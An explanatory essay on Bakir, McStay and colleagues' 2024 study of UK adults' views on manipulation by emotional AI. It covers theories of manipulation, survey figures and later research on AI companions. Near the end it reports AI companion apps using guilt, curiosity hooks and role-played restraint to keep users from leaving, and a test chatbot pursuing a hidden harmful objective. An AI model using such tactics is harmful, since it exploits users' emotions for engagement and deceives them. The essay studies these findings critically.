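# Manipulation by emotional AI: the study of UK adults' views by Bakir, McStay and colleagues, and what it means for regulation

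## Emotional AI and the idea of manipulation before the study

Emotional AI means computer systems that read human emotion and react to it. Car makers fit cabin sensors that track the driver's state, and social media companies rank posts partly by the feelings they provoke. These firms promise products that respond better to their users. Critics object on several grounds, including privacy and accuracy. Another objection, that whoever knows how a person feels can choose the moment and the message most likely to influence them, has drawn growing attention from lawmakers. The usual word for this is manipulation, but scholars disagree about what it means.

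Vian Bakir, Alexander Laffer, Andrew McStay, Diana Miranda and Lachlan Urquhart are academics in media, social science and law at the British universities of Bangor, Winchester, Stirling and Edinburgh. The Emotional AI Lab, based at Bangor, is an independent research group with members at several universities. It studies machines that read emotion or simulate empathy, and advises governments, companies and civil society about them. In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, published in June 2024, Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) used focus groups and a national survey to report what UK adults think about the power of such machines to manipulate people.

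### Two routes to a person's feelings

Bakir and colleagues define emotional AI as the software, sensors and other hardware "used to read and react to human emotions and feeling" through text, voice, cameras and measurements of the body. These systems simulate an understanding of emotion, but the definition doesn't require them to feel anything or to read emotions correctly. Reading emotions in this way is called emotion profiling, which means inferring a person's emotional state or tendencies from data. Emotion profiling has developed along two routes.

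Some emotional AI infers emotion from the body. Software codes facial expressions, analyses the voice or tracks the eyes, and wearable devices measure skin response, heart activity, breathing or muscle tension. Amazon, for instance, holds patents that describe a voice assistant that could infer emotion from speech and use it to tailor services, adverts and products. A customer who sounds miserable while asking about the weather might then hear an offer chosen to suit that mood.

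The other route uses what people write, post and click, with no need for a camera or microphone. It also relies on recommender systems, the programs that decide what each user sees next. Facebook is the standard example. In 2021 a whistleblower revealed that the algorithm ordering its News Feed gave outsized weight to emotional reactions, so a post that made people angry could reach more users than one they merely read.

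Researchers have challenged the accuracy of reading emotion from faces, found racial bias in it, and questioned whether anyone can infer inner feeling from outward signs at all. These criticisms apply less to a feed that learns from clicks, because it can learn what gets a response without correctly identifying the feeling behind it.

When the study appeared, it was unclear whether either route changes minds. There was almost no research on manipulation through body-based profiling. There was much more on social media, but the findings were mixed. Some experiments suggested that people who rely on emotion believe more fake news. But when researchers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, altered users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, they found large changes in behaviour on the platform and no measurable change in polarisation, views of the candidates or belief in false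 claims. They warned that the experiment came late in the campaign and could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. It also dealt with political attitudes, which are probably harder to shift than a decision to buy something at a bad moment.

### Three accounts and one advert

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and other activity when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could time their adverts to those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target adverts.

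Suppose a platform infers late one night that a sixteen-year-old feels worthless, and at that moment shows her an advert for a skin cream. Nothing in the advert is false. The 2024 article draws on three earlier accounts of manipulation, and applying each to this case helps show whether the platform is manipulating her.

Bakir had already approached the question through propaganda research. In *Organized Persuasive Communication*, Bakir, Herring and colleagues (2019) start from consent, which must be informed and freely given. Deception stops consent from being informed, whether by lying, distortion, omission or misdirection. Coercion stops it from being free, and so, in their view, do incentives (offering or providing benefits), because someone who agrees for the sake of a reward has not agreed freely. They accept emotional appeals that are honest, such as an anti-smoking campaign that shows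 children mourning a father who smoked. On this account, the advertiser does no wrong merely by playing on the girl's feelings. The accusation would have to be deception by omission, because the advertiser kept quiet about the timing to make her easier to persuade. That seems a fair extension of their account, though their own example of omission is a British government radio service whose reports reached the media without clearly stating their source.

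Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. It works by "exploiting the manipulee's cognitive (or affective) weaknesses and vulnerabilities" to steer that person's decision towards the manipulator's ends. (The 2024 article quotes this line with "manipulator's" in place of "manipulee's", apparently a copying error.) The only strictly necessary condition is that the influence is hidden. Exploiting a weakness is the means, and close targeting makes the practice more worrying.

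On this view, a manipulated choice can even be a good one. Suppose, they write, that you plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree you should not. Your friends, who know that you worry about your weight, share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, without telling you why. You read them and make the better choice not to drink, but your friends have still manipulated you.

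The mood-timed advert is the easiest case for Susser and colleagues. They call the practice described in the Facebook report manipulative "beyond any doubt", since few teenagers would know why that advert had appeared just then. That judgement doesn't establish that Facebook did this, or that it worked. They treat manipulation as a "success concept", as deceiving is and lying is not, so the word applies only if the influence affected the teenager's decision. Outsiders can rarely establish that, so Susser and colleagues mostly write about "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

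The remaining account comes from Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar known for defending "nudges", changes in how options are presented that steer people without taking any option away. For Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Sunstein's 2015 draft of *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* explains that without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree. In the draft, Sunstein has little objection to most advertising, where everybody knows the aim is to sell, and moods and associations are the normal tools. The ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and when the attempt succeeds in getting round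 deliberation. An advertiser who picks the hour at which a teenager is least able to think about a purchase is self-interested and is plainly trying to get round deliberation.

### Where the accounts part company

All three accounts can be used to condemn the secretly timed advert, which may be why the 2024 article presents their conclusions as similar. But small changes to the case make their conclusions differ.

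If the advert openly offered a discount instead of targeting people's moods, the 2019 consent test would treat the discount as an incentive and the advert as manipulative. Susser and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a similar case, in which a car dealership manager offers her sales team overtime pay to work late. They consider this persuasion because the staff can see the offer, weigh it and turn it down. Sunstein's test would presumably allow the discount too, since people can deliberate about a lower price.

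The consent test looks too wide here, because it would count every shop holding a sale as manipulative. Bakir and colleagues built their 2019 framework around organised campaigns, many of them run by states and large companies. Their examples include tax cuts promised before an election and the prospect of relief from American sanctions if Nicaraguans voted for the candidate Washington backed. The objection to incentives is much easier to accept when the party offering the benefit also has power over the person receiving it. But the definition is not limited to such cases, and the 2024 article repeats the ban on incentives without adding that limit.

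The accounts differ in a similar way over threats. Bakir and her co-authors (2019) class coercion as a form of manipulation. Susser and colleagues treat coercion and manipulation as different wrongs, because people under threat almost always know what is happening to them.

If the platform targets the girl's mood again but adds a label saying that she is seeing the advert because her recent posts suggest she feels low, Susser and colleagues would no longer count it as manipulation. In their view, once people notice an influence they can weigh it like any other consideration. If the girl buys the cream anyway, she has acted on bad reasons, or, if she truly could not resist, the advertiser has coerced her. The consent test gives a similar result, because the platform no longer withholds the reason she is seeing the advert. Sunstein's test does not, because someone who feels worthless at midnight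 can read the label and still be in no state to deliberate. The 2015 draft concludes that transparency does not justify manipulation. This difference matters to regulators because a disclosure rule solves the problem if the fault is secrecy, but may do very little if the fault is catching people when they cannot think straight.

Each side has criticised the other's key term. Sunstein thinks "hidden" is too hard to define, and asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on reliable assumptions, and that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. They say the influence would be hidden in the relevant sense if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to add the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking.

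That reply works fairly well, but their counter-argument is weaker. They argue that "sufficiently" is a value judgement, so if the police are justified in tricking a kidnapper, they must have engaged the kidnapper's deliberation sufficiently and cannot have manipulated anyone. Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote to his draft, where he explained that the word refers to how much reflection is involved, not to whether the act is justified. Their complaint still holds to the extent that nobody can say how much reflection is enough.

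Sunstein's later book *Manipulation* offers a new definition for the digital age. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein describes manipulation as trickery that prevents people from using their capacity to deliberate. Trickery is much closer to hidden influence than the 2016 wording was.

Researchers also disagree about the role of reason in manipulation. Susser and colleagues say the issue is awareness, not rationality, because a person can decide rationally while being manipulated and can act irrationally without being manipulated. Bakir and colleagues, however, go on to include damage to rational thought among the ways manipulation occurs.

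The 2024 article says the scholars share the idea that manipulation undermines autonomy, meaning the freedom to choose, reflect and deliberate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a companion paper written for policymakers, argue that the deeper harm of online manipulation is its challenge to autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, rejects the link. It argues that a manipulator can succeed while leaving the target fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces people's autonomy has to show it by empirical testing. On that view, the 2024 article's definition assumes an effect on autonomy that researchers would first need to test for.

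Bakir and colleagues touch on another limit of the older accounts when they remark that earlier scholars of digital manipulation assumed people would control the systems and supply the intent. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden deliberately, and Sunstein also requires an intentional manipulator. But an advertising system might learn from sales figures alone that skin cream sells after midnight to teenagers who have posted something sad. The girl would be in the same position even if no employee had chosen to exploit anyone or knew about the pattern.

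### What nobody had asked the public

By the early 2020s, there was plenty of theory about manipulation and some evidence about its effects, but very little research on what ordinary people thought of it. General surveys of UK attitudes to AI showed that people disliked the sale of their data for commercial manipulation and feared what profiling and deepfakes (AI-made audio or video of things people never said or did) might do to elections. A few narrower projects on emotion profiling, on social media or by organisations ranging from healthcare providers to political campaigns, had found unease about exploitation.

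The closest precedent is *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices* (McStay and Rosner, 2021), which studied the views of British and American experts on "emotoys", toys that detect a child's emotions and respond to them. According to Bakir and colleagues, the experts saw some good uses for nudging children but worried that technology which influences emotion amounts to "outright manipulation". They counted parents among its targets, especially those who are stressed, worn out or unsure with digital devices. A survey of UK parents in the same project found concern about where children's data would go.

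Bakir and colleagues thought this literature fell short because manipulation had never been its main question and each project had covered only a few of the settings in which companies now profile emotion. They also had a practical reason to fill the gap, since the EU was drafting an AI Act that treated manipulation as a real threat, and in 2023 the UK government had called engagement with the public's expectations a critical part of dealing with new AI risks. Their claim to novelty is modest, and it fits the survey better than the focus groups, whose moderators asked about emotion profiling in general and left participants to bring up manipulation themselves.

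## What UK adults were asked and what they said, 2021 to 2022

Few people have settled opinions on questions such as whether a toy should read a child's mood, so Bakir and colleagues began with design fiction, which places a technology in an invented everyday story so that people can discuss it. During 2021 they ran ten online focus groups with 46 people from a professional research panel. Groups usually had four or five members and lasted under two hours. A moderator took them through the story of a character who encounters emotion profiling in seven settings: a Facebook feed, a child's toy, a home assistant, a music service, a bus station sensor, software that coaches sales staff during calls, and a hire car.

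Three of the groups (12 people) were aged 18 to 34 and three (13 people) were 65 or over. Two groups were made up of people who identify as disabled (10) and two of people from ethnic minorities (11). The researchers wanted a wide range of views rather than a nationally representative sample. Earlier studies had found older adults much less comfortable with emotion profiling than younger ones. Disabled people might gain more than most from technology that helps with communication or work, but they are also at greater risk if it relies on a fixed standard for normal expressions. But the groups' views on manipulation differed little.

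### A dancing bear and a dinosaur

In most of the seven settings, participants made a simple either/or choice and talked about it. The moderator then showed them a good and a bad outcome of the same scenario, a technique called ContraVision, to draw out a wider range of reactions. The researchers kept both outcomes mild to avoid steering participants towards utopian or catastrophic views. Two settings led participants to talk about what Bakir and colleagues classed as manipulation.

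In the first scenario, the character is scrolling through Facebook and finds a video shared by a friend. It features an animated dancing bear and appears to show David Attenborough, the British natural history broadcaster. Participants chose thumbs up or thumbs down before the moderator discussed the fact that the video was a deepfake. In the good outcome, Facebook sends the character to its climate information page, which corrects the false claim that climate change does not affect polar bears. In the bad outcome, the feed fills with conspiracy theories, including one that Covid vaccines are a ploy to connect people to the 5G phone network. This was plausible because Facebook had let advertisers target people it classed as interested in pseudoscience or in "vaccine controversies".

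In the second setting, a shop, the character is thinking of buying a "Dino-emotion toy", made by an invented company called AffecTech, for a friend's child. The emotoy picks up speech and facial expressions and responds with 99 roars, grunts, coos and head postures. According to the box, the toy will also profile the child, monitor their wellbeing, offer parenting advice and recommend other AffecTech products. Participants decided whether to buy it and then read two online reviews. A five-star reviewer found the toy funny and responsive and said it helped with understanding the child's feelings, while a one-star reviewer worried about where the data was going.

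Participants liked much of this. The bears made them laugh, and some preferred adverts that matched their interests. Several could imagine a child enjoying the dinosaur's reactions. One younger participant called the dinosaur a "decent substitute" when parents are busy, and an older participant thought AffecTech could use what it learned from one child to help others.

The worries about Facebook were mostly about false information. Alice, from one of the younger groups, said her aunt, a nurse, had refused the Covid vaccine and would not let other family members have it. Alice blamed what her aunt had read on Facebook. Carol, also from a younger group, had read something on Facebook "mindlessly" and later caught herself repeating it almost word for word, like a headline. The worries about the toy were about money and the effect on parents. Ron, from an older group, suspected that the toy would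 notice a child stumbling over certain words so that the company could sell the parents a product for it. "That's the whole point of it", he said. Others thought the toy's reports would make parents feel inadequate or anxious.

Bakir and colleagues sorted these fears into two kinds of manipulation, one that exploits weaknesses and one that damages rational thought. These categories were largely the researchers' own, since only one of the participants they quote uses any form of the word "manipulate". That participant, who knew about emotion profiling from a former job, said that human emotion is "not supposed to be manipulated by someone else".

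The stories partly shaped the answers. Alice spoke about vaccines while discussing a story whose bad outcome was a vaccine conspiracy theory, and Ron drew his conclusion from a box that advertised further products. In one group, the moderator asked whether it would be "worse" if Facebook profiled feelings as well as likes, although a later question asked about possible benefits. This doesn't make the fears insincere. Alice was presumably describing a real aunt, and many families argued about vaccines in 2021. But nobody in the group could know whether the aunt had seen the material because of emotion profiling, a friend's post or an ordinary search. The focus groups are good evidence of the kinds of harm people can imagine or think they have seen, but not of how common those worries are, which the survey was meant to measure.

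### From 46 people to 2,068

The survey company ICM Unlimited questioned 2,068 UK adults online between 29 June and 1 July 2022, and weighted the results to represent the population. The questions were part of an omnibus, a survey that combines questions from several clients. Respondents read short descriptions of ten uses of emotional AI. Eight of the descriptions had no questions about manipulation: care homes for the elderly, policing, private security, schools, employment, cars, home robots and political campaigning. Bakir and colleagues added the other two uses because of what they had heard in the focus groups.

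One description covered deepfakes and bots. Deepfakes can deliver "emotionally powerful but false messages" attributed to politicians and celebrities, while bots are programs that pass for human users and make a message look more popular than it is. The other description covered toys for children up to 12. These toys hold basic conversations and judge emotion from tone of voice, so that they can adapt a game or cheer up a sad child. After each description, respondents said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with one favourable statement and two that expressed concern.

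| Statement, in paraphrase | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Agree, aged 25–34 | Agree, aged 75+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deepfakes and bots** | | | | | |
| I'd be comfortable with their use to promote political and social causes | 19% | 59% | 22% | 34% | 5% |
| I'd be concerned because it will be harder to tell which messages or people are real | 72% | 9% | 19% | 72% | 84% |
| I'd be concerned because it will be harder to tell what is really popular | 73% | 7% | 21% | 72% | 90% |
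| **Emotoys** | | | | | |
| I'd be comfortable, it sounds fun, and I wish I'd had one | 38% | 34% | 28% | 48% | 31% |
| I'd be concerned about what the toy says to the child and advises the child to do or think | 63% | 13% | 24% | 64% | 68% |
| I'd be concerned about where the emotion data goes and who could use it, such as advertisers | 68% | 9% | 22% | 68% | 79% |

The published tables label these columns "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" instead of "agree" and "disagree". For the favourable statements, "uncomfortable" means that the person disagreed. For the others, it means that the person agreed with a statement beginning "I would have concerns". Respondents did not themselves say that they were "uncomfortable" with, for example, where a toy's data goes.

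The relabelling matters because a person can be both comfortable and concerned, as some respondents were. Since 38% agreed that the toy sounded fun and 68% agreed that they would worry about its data, at least 6% agreed with both statements. Among 25- to 34-year-olds, the overlap was at least 16%.

Age made the largest difference to the answers, and the researchers found no strong pattern by any other characteristic. But the age gap was much wider for comfort than for concern. Adults aged 25 to 34 were nearly seven times as likely as those aged 75 and over to accept deepfakes and bots in political and social campaigns, yet 72% of them worried about telling real from fake, the same as the national figure. Concern about what a toy might say hardly rose with age. It was 68% among both those aged 18 to 24 and the over-75s, with an unexplained dip to 51% at ages 45 to 54. Younger adults were more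 willing to see the tools used, but most of them still had worries.

### What the percentages can bear

For a random sample of 2,068 people, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. That figure is nominal here, because members of an online panel have volunteered to answer surveys and people without internet access can't take part. The lack of people without internet access probably affects the oldest group most, since 75-year-olds who fill in online surveys are not typical of their age. The margin is also wider within each age band. If the bands were equal in size, each would have about 300 people and a margin of nearly six points.

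The wording of the statements matters much more than these errors. In the same survey, 34% of respondents counted as "uncomfortable" with the toy when the statement was that it sounds like fun, and 68% did when the statement was about data. Both figures are correct, but neither is the overall level of public discomfort with emotoys.

Bakir and colleagues concede two problems with the wording. All three statements about deepfakes and bots use the term "digital manipulation tools". The researchers meant "manipulation" neutrally, as in manipulating an image, but they accept that respondents may have read it negatively. They also accept that the statements about toys each combined several ideas. Someone who fears that the toy will say something rude and someone who fears that it will shape the child's beliefs would both agree with the same statement. The favourable statement has this flaw too,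 since agreeing with it means being comfortable with the toy, finding it fun and wishing to have owned one. Someone with no objection to the toy might disagree simply because they don't wish they had owned one.

The 68% is hard to interpret as a view on manipulation because the survey statement combines several concerns. It covers where the data goes and who could get at it, with advertisers selling to the child as an example, so someone worried only about hackers would agree. It also leaves out Ron's concern about the company using the child's difficulties to sell to the *parents*.

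The deepfake questions have a more serious problem, which the researchers do not raise. The description never mentions anyone profiling the viewer's emotions. An introduction to the whole survey mentions technologies that measure emotion, but the deepfakes and bots in this item could be sent to everybody at random. The messages are emotional and, according to the description, also false, so a respondent who dislikes political lies would have good reason to object whether or not emotional AI was involved. The researchers point out that deepfakes can serve good causes, and cite a Pakistani climate project in which today's world leaders apologise from the year 2032 for having done too little. Viewers would know the speech was not real. The description includes no such uses, only false messages, so it is perhaps surprising that 19% of respondents were comfortable.

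Each statement of concern is also leading. It begins with "I would have concerns", and the deepfake statement presents the reason as fact, that the tools "will make it harder" to know what is real. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they are shown, and there were two statements of concern for every favourable one. This tendency can't explain the whole result, because the same respondents mostly did not agree that they would be comfortable with deepfakes in campaigns, but it means 72% is probably somewhat high. A question offering a choice between "this would worry me" and "this would not worry me much" would have been a better test.

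The article's summary sometimes overstates the results in its tables. According to the summary, "only small minorities" saw the positive side of these uses. That is fair for deepfakes, but more people were comfortable with the toys than not, by 38% to 34%.

The survey still shows that in the summer of 2022 most UK adults, when prompted, said they worried about being unable to tell real messages from fake ones and about what companies might do with a child's emotional data. The differences between age groups are more reliable than the totals, because every group read the same wording. The questions don't fully support the claim that large majorities fear manipulation *by emotional AI*, especially for deepfakes. The answers also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after the survey, and respondents were judging toys with "basic conversations" as something manufacturers hoped to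 build.

### Patents and payments

Two papers from 2023 had already suggested that a single figure for comfort with emotional AI would hide a lot of variation in people's views. One of them, *Human-First, Please* (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2023), used qualitative research to explore what a varied set of British people thought of Amazon and Spotify patents for systems that profile emotion from biometric data (measurements of the body or its behaviour). The 2024 article draws on that paper's warning that such systems can build in a value-laden idea of what counts as normal, which is partly why the researchers recruited disabled participants separately.

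*Blurring the moral limits of data markets* (2023), by the same three researchers, reports a survey of a representative sample of UK adults about a "data dividend", a payment for giving organisations data about one's body and emotions. People would sell this data through a personal information management system, a service that handles their data on their behalf. Attitudes varied with the respondent's background, the type of data and the type of organisation buying it. The paper uses the philosopher Michael Sandel's argument that markets should have moral limits, and finds it valuable for protecting people least able to protect their own freedoms, such as the poor. It also concludes that the context in which data is used blurs where those limits should lie.

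If people distinguish between buyers when they are offered money for their emotional data, they would presumably also distinguish between a toy company, a hospital and an advertiser. The 2022 statement about toys did not let them do so. A data dividend also conflicts with the 2019 consent test, which rules out incentives such as payment.

### Views since ChatGPT

The group's next national survey was about AI companions, chatbots designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship. For *UK National Survey on Attitudes to AI Companions* (McStay and Bakir, 2025), a polling company asked 2,073 UK adults 22 closed questions from 10 to 12 December 2024, according to the data record. The results appeared in March 2025.

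McStay and Bakir (2025) found in *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance* that people saw possible benefits in education, convenience, entertainment and relief from loneliness. They also had significant concerns about emotional dependency, risks to children and deception by machines designed to seem human. Younger adults were again more open and older ones more worried, and most respondents favoured regulation. The "moral threshold" of the title is the point at which human-like design stops being acceptable, particularly when users can't be sure whether the system has intentions or emotional depth of its own. Ron's worry was different, because he knew the dinosaur was a product and his complaint was about the company behind it.

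YouGov also found discomfort in *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, where 75% said they would be uncomfortable forming a long-term connection with an AI companion and only 14% said they were familiar with the technology. The technology news site DIGIT reported that 52% of those polled would most want one for everyday tasks, while 9% mentioned emotional support and 2% a romantic partner.

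The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* describes an online survey of 2,000 adults, in which 31% of regular chatbot users had used chatbots for personal and emotional support, such as talking through a problem. This is compatible with the discomfort people reported, since regular users are a select group and many people who would never want a "long-term connection" with a machine will still ask it about a family argument. But it is a reason not to use stated discomfort to predict behaviour.

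The most detailed figures on use come from teenagers. The *UK National Survey on Teen AI Companion User Attitudes to AI Companions* (2026) covered 1,009 users aged 13 to 18 between 7 and 17 November 2025. According to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 56% of them believed that AI companions can think or understand, but 77% said that AI companions cannot feel. Some 53% had moderate to complete trust in the companions' information and advice, while 13% distrusted it, and 52% had confided in an AI about something important or serious at least once. But 44% said they would never choose an AI over a real person for a serious matter, and 44% found talking to an AI less satisfying than talking to friends, while 32% found it more satisfying.

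All of these are percentages of users. The researchers screened 1,279 teenagers and found that 270 did not use AI companions, so about 79% did (McStay, 2026, *Intimate Functionality*). On that basis, roughly four in ten of the teenagers screened had confided something serious to an AI. The 79% depends on a broad idea of what counts as a companion. Most users (78%) named ChatGPT, and their main reason for using a companion was to get advice. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%.

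McStay thinks that teenagers' belief that AI understands them helps explain why they trust its advice and tell it things. This is a reasonable guess, but the headline figures don't establish it, because they don't show whether the teenagers who think AI understands them are the same ones who trust it. If it is right, emulated empathy, behaviour that makes an AI system appear to understand and care about a person's feelings, would give a would-be manipulator both information and influence. McStay also writes that 7% are "withdrawing into these relationships", but according to Bangor University, those teenagers reported that AI was replacing some of their human friendships. Another 26% said it was helping them make more friends, and 67% said it made no difference.

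## Two kinds of manipulation, and whether the distinction holds

Bakir and colleagues found that people in the focus groups feared two kinds of manipulation. In the first, someone uses emotion profiling "covertly to exploit users' cognitive or affective weaknesses and vulnerabilities". In the second, emotion profiling "damages people's capacity for rational thought and action". Participants feared the first kind in both the Facebook and the toy scenarios, but the second only in the Facebook one. The researchers offer this distinction to policymakers as a guide to which protections people need.

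The researchers take their wording for exploitation almost unchanged from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Damage is their own addition, drawn from four stories about people acting against their own interests. Alice told of the aunt who refused a vaccine, and Carol of the headline she repeated. Joanne, from an older group, knew someone who was "a bag of nerves" and kept passing on conspiracy material despite knowing that some of it was deepfaked. Lauren, from one of the groups of disabled people, said that people who start with a piece of fake news can end up "doing things they didn't want to do".

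Bakir and her co-authors read these as accounts of irrational behaviour and conclude that the earlier definitions had left something out. Those definitions cover deceiving people, coercing them, offering them incentives, exploiting their weaknesses and bypassing their capacity to reflect. The researchers don't say what is missing, but presumably it is damage to that capacity, which survives in all these cases. A teenager who buys a skin cream at a bad moment could still think it over properly the next morning, but not if her capacity to reflect had been damaged.

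### Is damage really different?

Bakir and colleagues do not test the distinction, and it has some weak points. Two participants described their reasoning failing briefly and then recovering. Carol noticed what she was doing, and Niamh, another younger participant, said she had found false posts convincing and then checked them on Google. The researchers accept that the manipulation seems temporary in both cases, and describe Carol's as bypassing rational thought. But Sunstein's account already covers bypassing. The aunt is harder to classify. Still, people can reason competently from false premises, and in that case the wrong is deception, which is also on the older list.

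Joanne's acquaintance is the most plausible case of damage, since someone who shares what they know to be fake has arguably lost some ability to act on their own judgement. A good defence of the category could start from this case. Months of alarming posts might leave a person chronically anxious, or in the habit of sharing before thinking, and they might then reason worse about subjects the feed never touched. Unlike a bypass, such damage would remain after the trick was exposed, which matters for policy. Researchers could test for it, but not with ten group discussions. The 2024 article also doesn't specify how long or how general an impairment must be to count.

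The two kinds also overlap, because exploitation is a means and damage is a result. The researchers use the stories from Joanne, Lauren and Carol to illustrate both. In *Sociology of emotion and affect*, Bellocchi, Graham and colleagues (2025) introduced the journal's collection of articles that included the study. Their editorial combines the two kinds, describing participants as fearing that AI might exploit people's weaknesses in a way that damages their capacity for rational thought. This description loses the distinction but arguably fits the stories better. One reply is that overlapping categories can still be useful, much as a police report records both the weapon and the injury.

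Fears of damage also seem to have come up outside the Facebook scenario. Bina, from one of the ethnic minority groups, worried that the toy might "correct your kid" in a way that suited the AI and not the parents' values. A child is still learning to reason, so this seems at least as close to damage as Carol's headline. Some of the toy stories don't fit exploitation well either. Phillip, an older participant, thought the toy was "playing for the hypochondriac parent", but he based this on phrases printed on the box, so the appeal was hardly covert.

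### Emotion profiling or just false posts?

None of the four stories about damage shows emotion profiling. Joanne's acquaintance sent her the conspiracy material personally, and a false post can frighten people whether or not a computer has assessed their mood. Ron, by contrast, describes the mechanism he suspects in the toy, from reading the child's emotions to selling to the parents.

The best defence of the Facebook stories is that people have to see a post before they can pass it on. A feed that promotes posts that get emotional reactions, as Facebook's reportedly did, would show alarming posts more often to people who react to them. Emotion profiling could therefore plausibly have contributed to what Joanne and Alice described. But the evidence for this comes from research on platforms, and the participants' stories add little to it.

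The survey can't settle the matter because the researchers did not ask about the two kinds separately. The statement about advertisers using a toy's data comes fairly close to exploitation. The deepfake statements were about whether it would be harder "for me" to know what is real or popular. Being unable to spot a good forgery is not a failure of reason, and worrying about it may be reasonable. A survey covering ten technologies has little room for definitions, but the answers don't show whether the public recognises two kinds of manipulation or which one it fears more.

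### A remedy for each

Bakir and colleagues recommend strong social protections against exploitation. They write that regulators "should not be timid" and that precaution should take priority over enabling innovation in AI. They don't say which practices this approach would stop.

Against damage, they consider several milder measures and find problems with all of them:

- **Media literacy.** Research they cite found that such interventions reduce belief in true information as well as false. People's fears, habits and sense of identity can also undermine the lessons.
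- **Content moderation.** Removing false or unbalanced posts can conflict with free speech, and users with minority beliefs may see it as censorship.
- **Prompts.** When platforms show people information about a post they are about to view, UK users get annoyed and increasingly ignore it.
- **Labels.** Not every audience will understand a label saying that someone has altered a video. Good forensic analysis is also scarce, and malicious actors can exploit the delay before it arrives.

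They suggest that the answer may be to tackle the emotion profiling used to spread and target the content. Regulators would encourage ways to engage people that don't rely on this profiling, and "socially oriented developers" would look for them. The researchers acknowledge that this challenges the dominant platforms' business models.

Oddly, this makes the remedy for damage more radical than the remedy for exploitation. The remedy for damage would address much of both problems, because a company that doesn't profile emotions can't use the profiles to find people's weaknesses. The distinction is therefore less useful for policy than the researchers suggest. The proposal also assumes that profiling is the main cause of the damage. If false posts are harmful even without profiling, the harm will continue because people will still send them to each other.

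Later evidence on prompts is more encouraging. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that flags a chatbot's manipulative messages during a conversation, highlights the wording and explains what the chatbot may be trying to achieve. They asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the warnings shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who did not. This fits the view that manipulation depends on staying hidden, although some influence remained.

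But everyone in the experiment was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show what happens when most chatbots are honest and some warnings are false alarms, or whether people would start ignoring the warnings after a month. In earlier interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues found that participants rarely used a side panel listing every tactic, and described the amount of information as overwhelming.

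### Does such manipulation work?

Bakir and colleagues call the claim that emotion profiling can secretly manipulate people "largely unresolved". They rely heavily on the experiments with Meta around the 2020 US election. One of these, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 Facebook users and lasted three months. The researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources to 36% of what the treatment group saw, against 54% in the control group. The treatment group saw less uncivil language and less content from repeat spreaders of misinformation, but eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims, did not measurably change. They could rule out all but small effects on these attitudes, below 0.12 standard deviations.

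Another experiment replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with posts in reverse chronological order. People spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content on both, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. This is a problem for the proposal to tackle profiling. Turning off the whole ranking system is much cruder than removing emotional signals from it, but the result shows that a less personalised feed is not necessarily more truthful.

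Neither experiment isolated emotion, and neither could show how years of using Facebook had already affected people. The second gap may be important. An independent experiment, reported by PsyPost (2026), found that the feed algorithm on X (formerly Twitter) shifted users' political opinions to the right. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had found no effect because they turned the algorithm off after users' first exposure to it had already had a lasting effect. If so, we can learn little from the Meta results about influence that had built up beforehand. But a change of opinion isn't evidence of damaged reasoning, and it may not be manipulation, since a good argument can also change people's minds.

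#### Companions that won't say goodbye

The clearest evidence of emotional pressure in real products comes from AI companions. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a language model pose as a user on six apps. It chatted briefly and then said goodbye, repeating this 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some used guilt to discourage the user from leaving, some hinted at a reason to stay, and a few role-played physical restraint. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which suggests that they result from design choices and are avoidable.

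The researchers then tested the replies on 1,161 US adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages after a neutral farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". De Freitas and colleagues report increases in engagement of up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment or guilt, explained the extra engagement. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

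This is relevant to exploitation but doesn't match it exactly. The companion used a fixed reply to a goodbye and did not need to read anyone's mood. The tactics weren't fully covert, because a further experiment found that they made people feel more manipulated. The hidden part is arguably the commercial reason for keeping the user in the conversation. Keeping someone for an extra minute and a half is a small harm, but an app can repeat the tactics at every goodbye.

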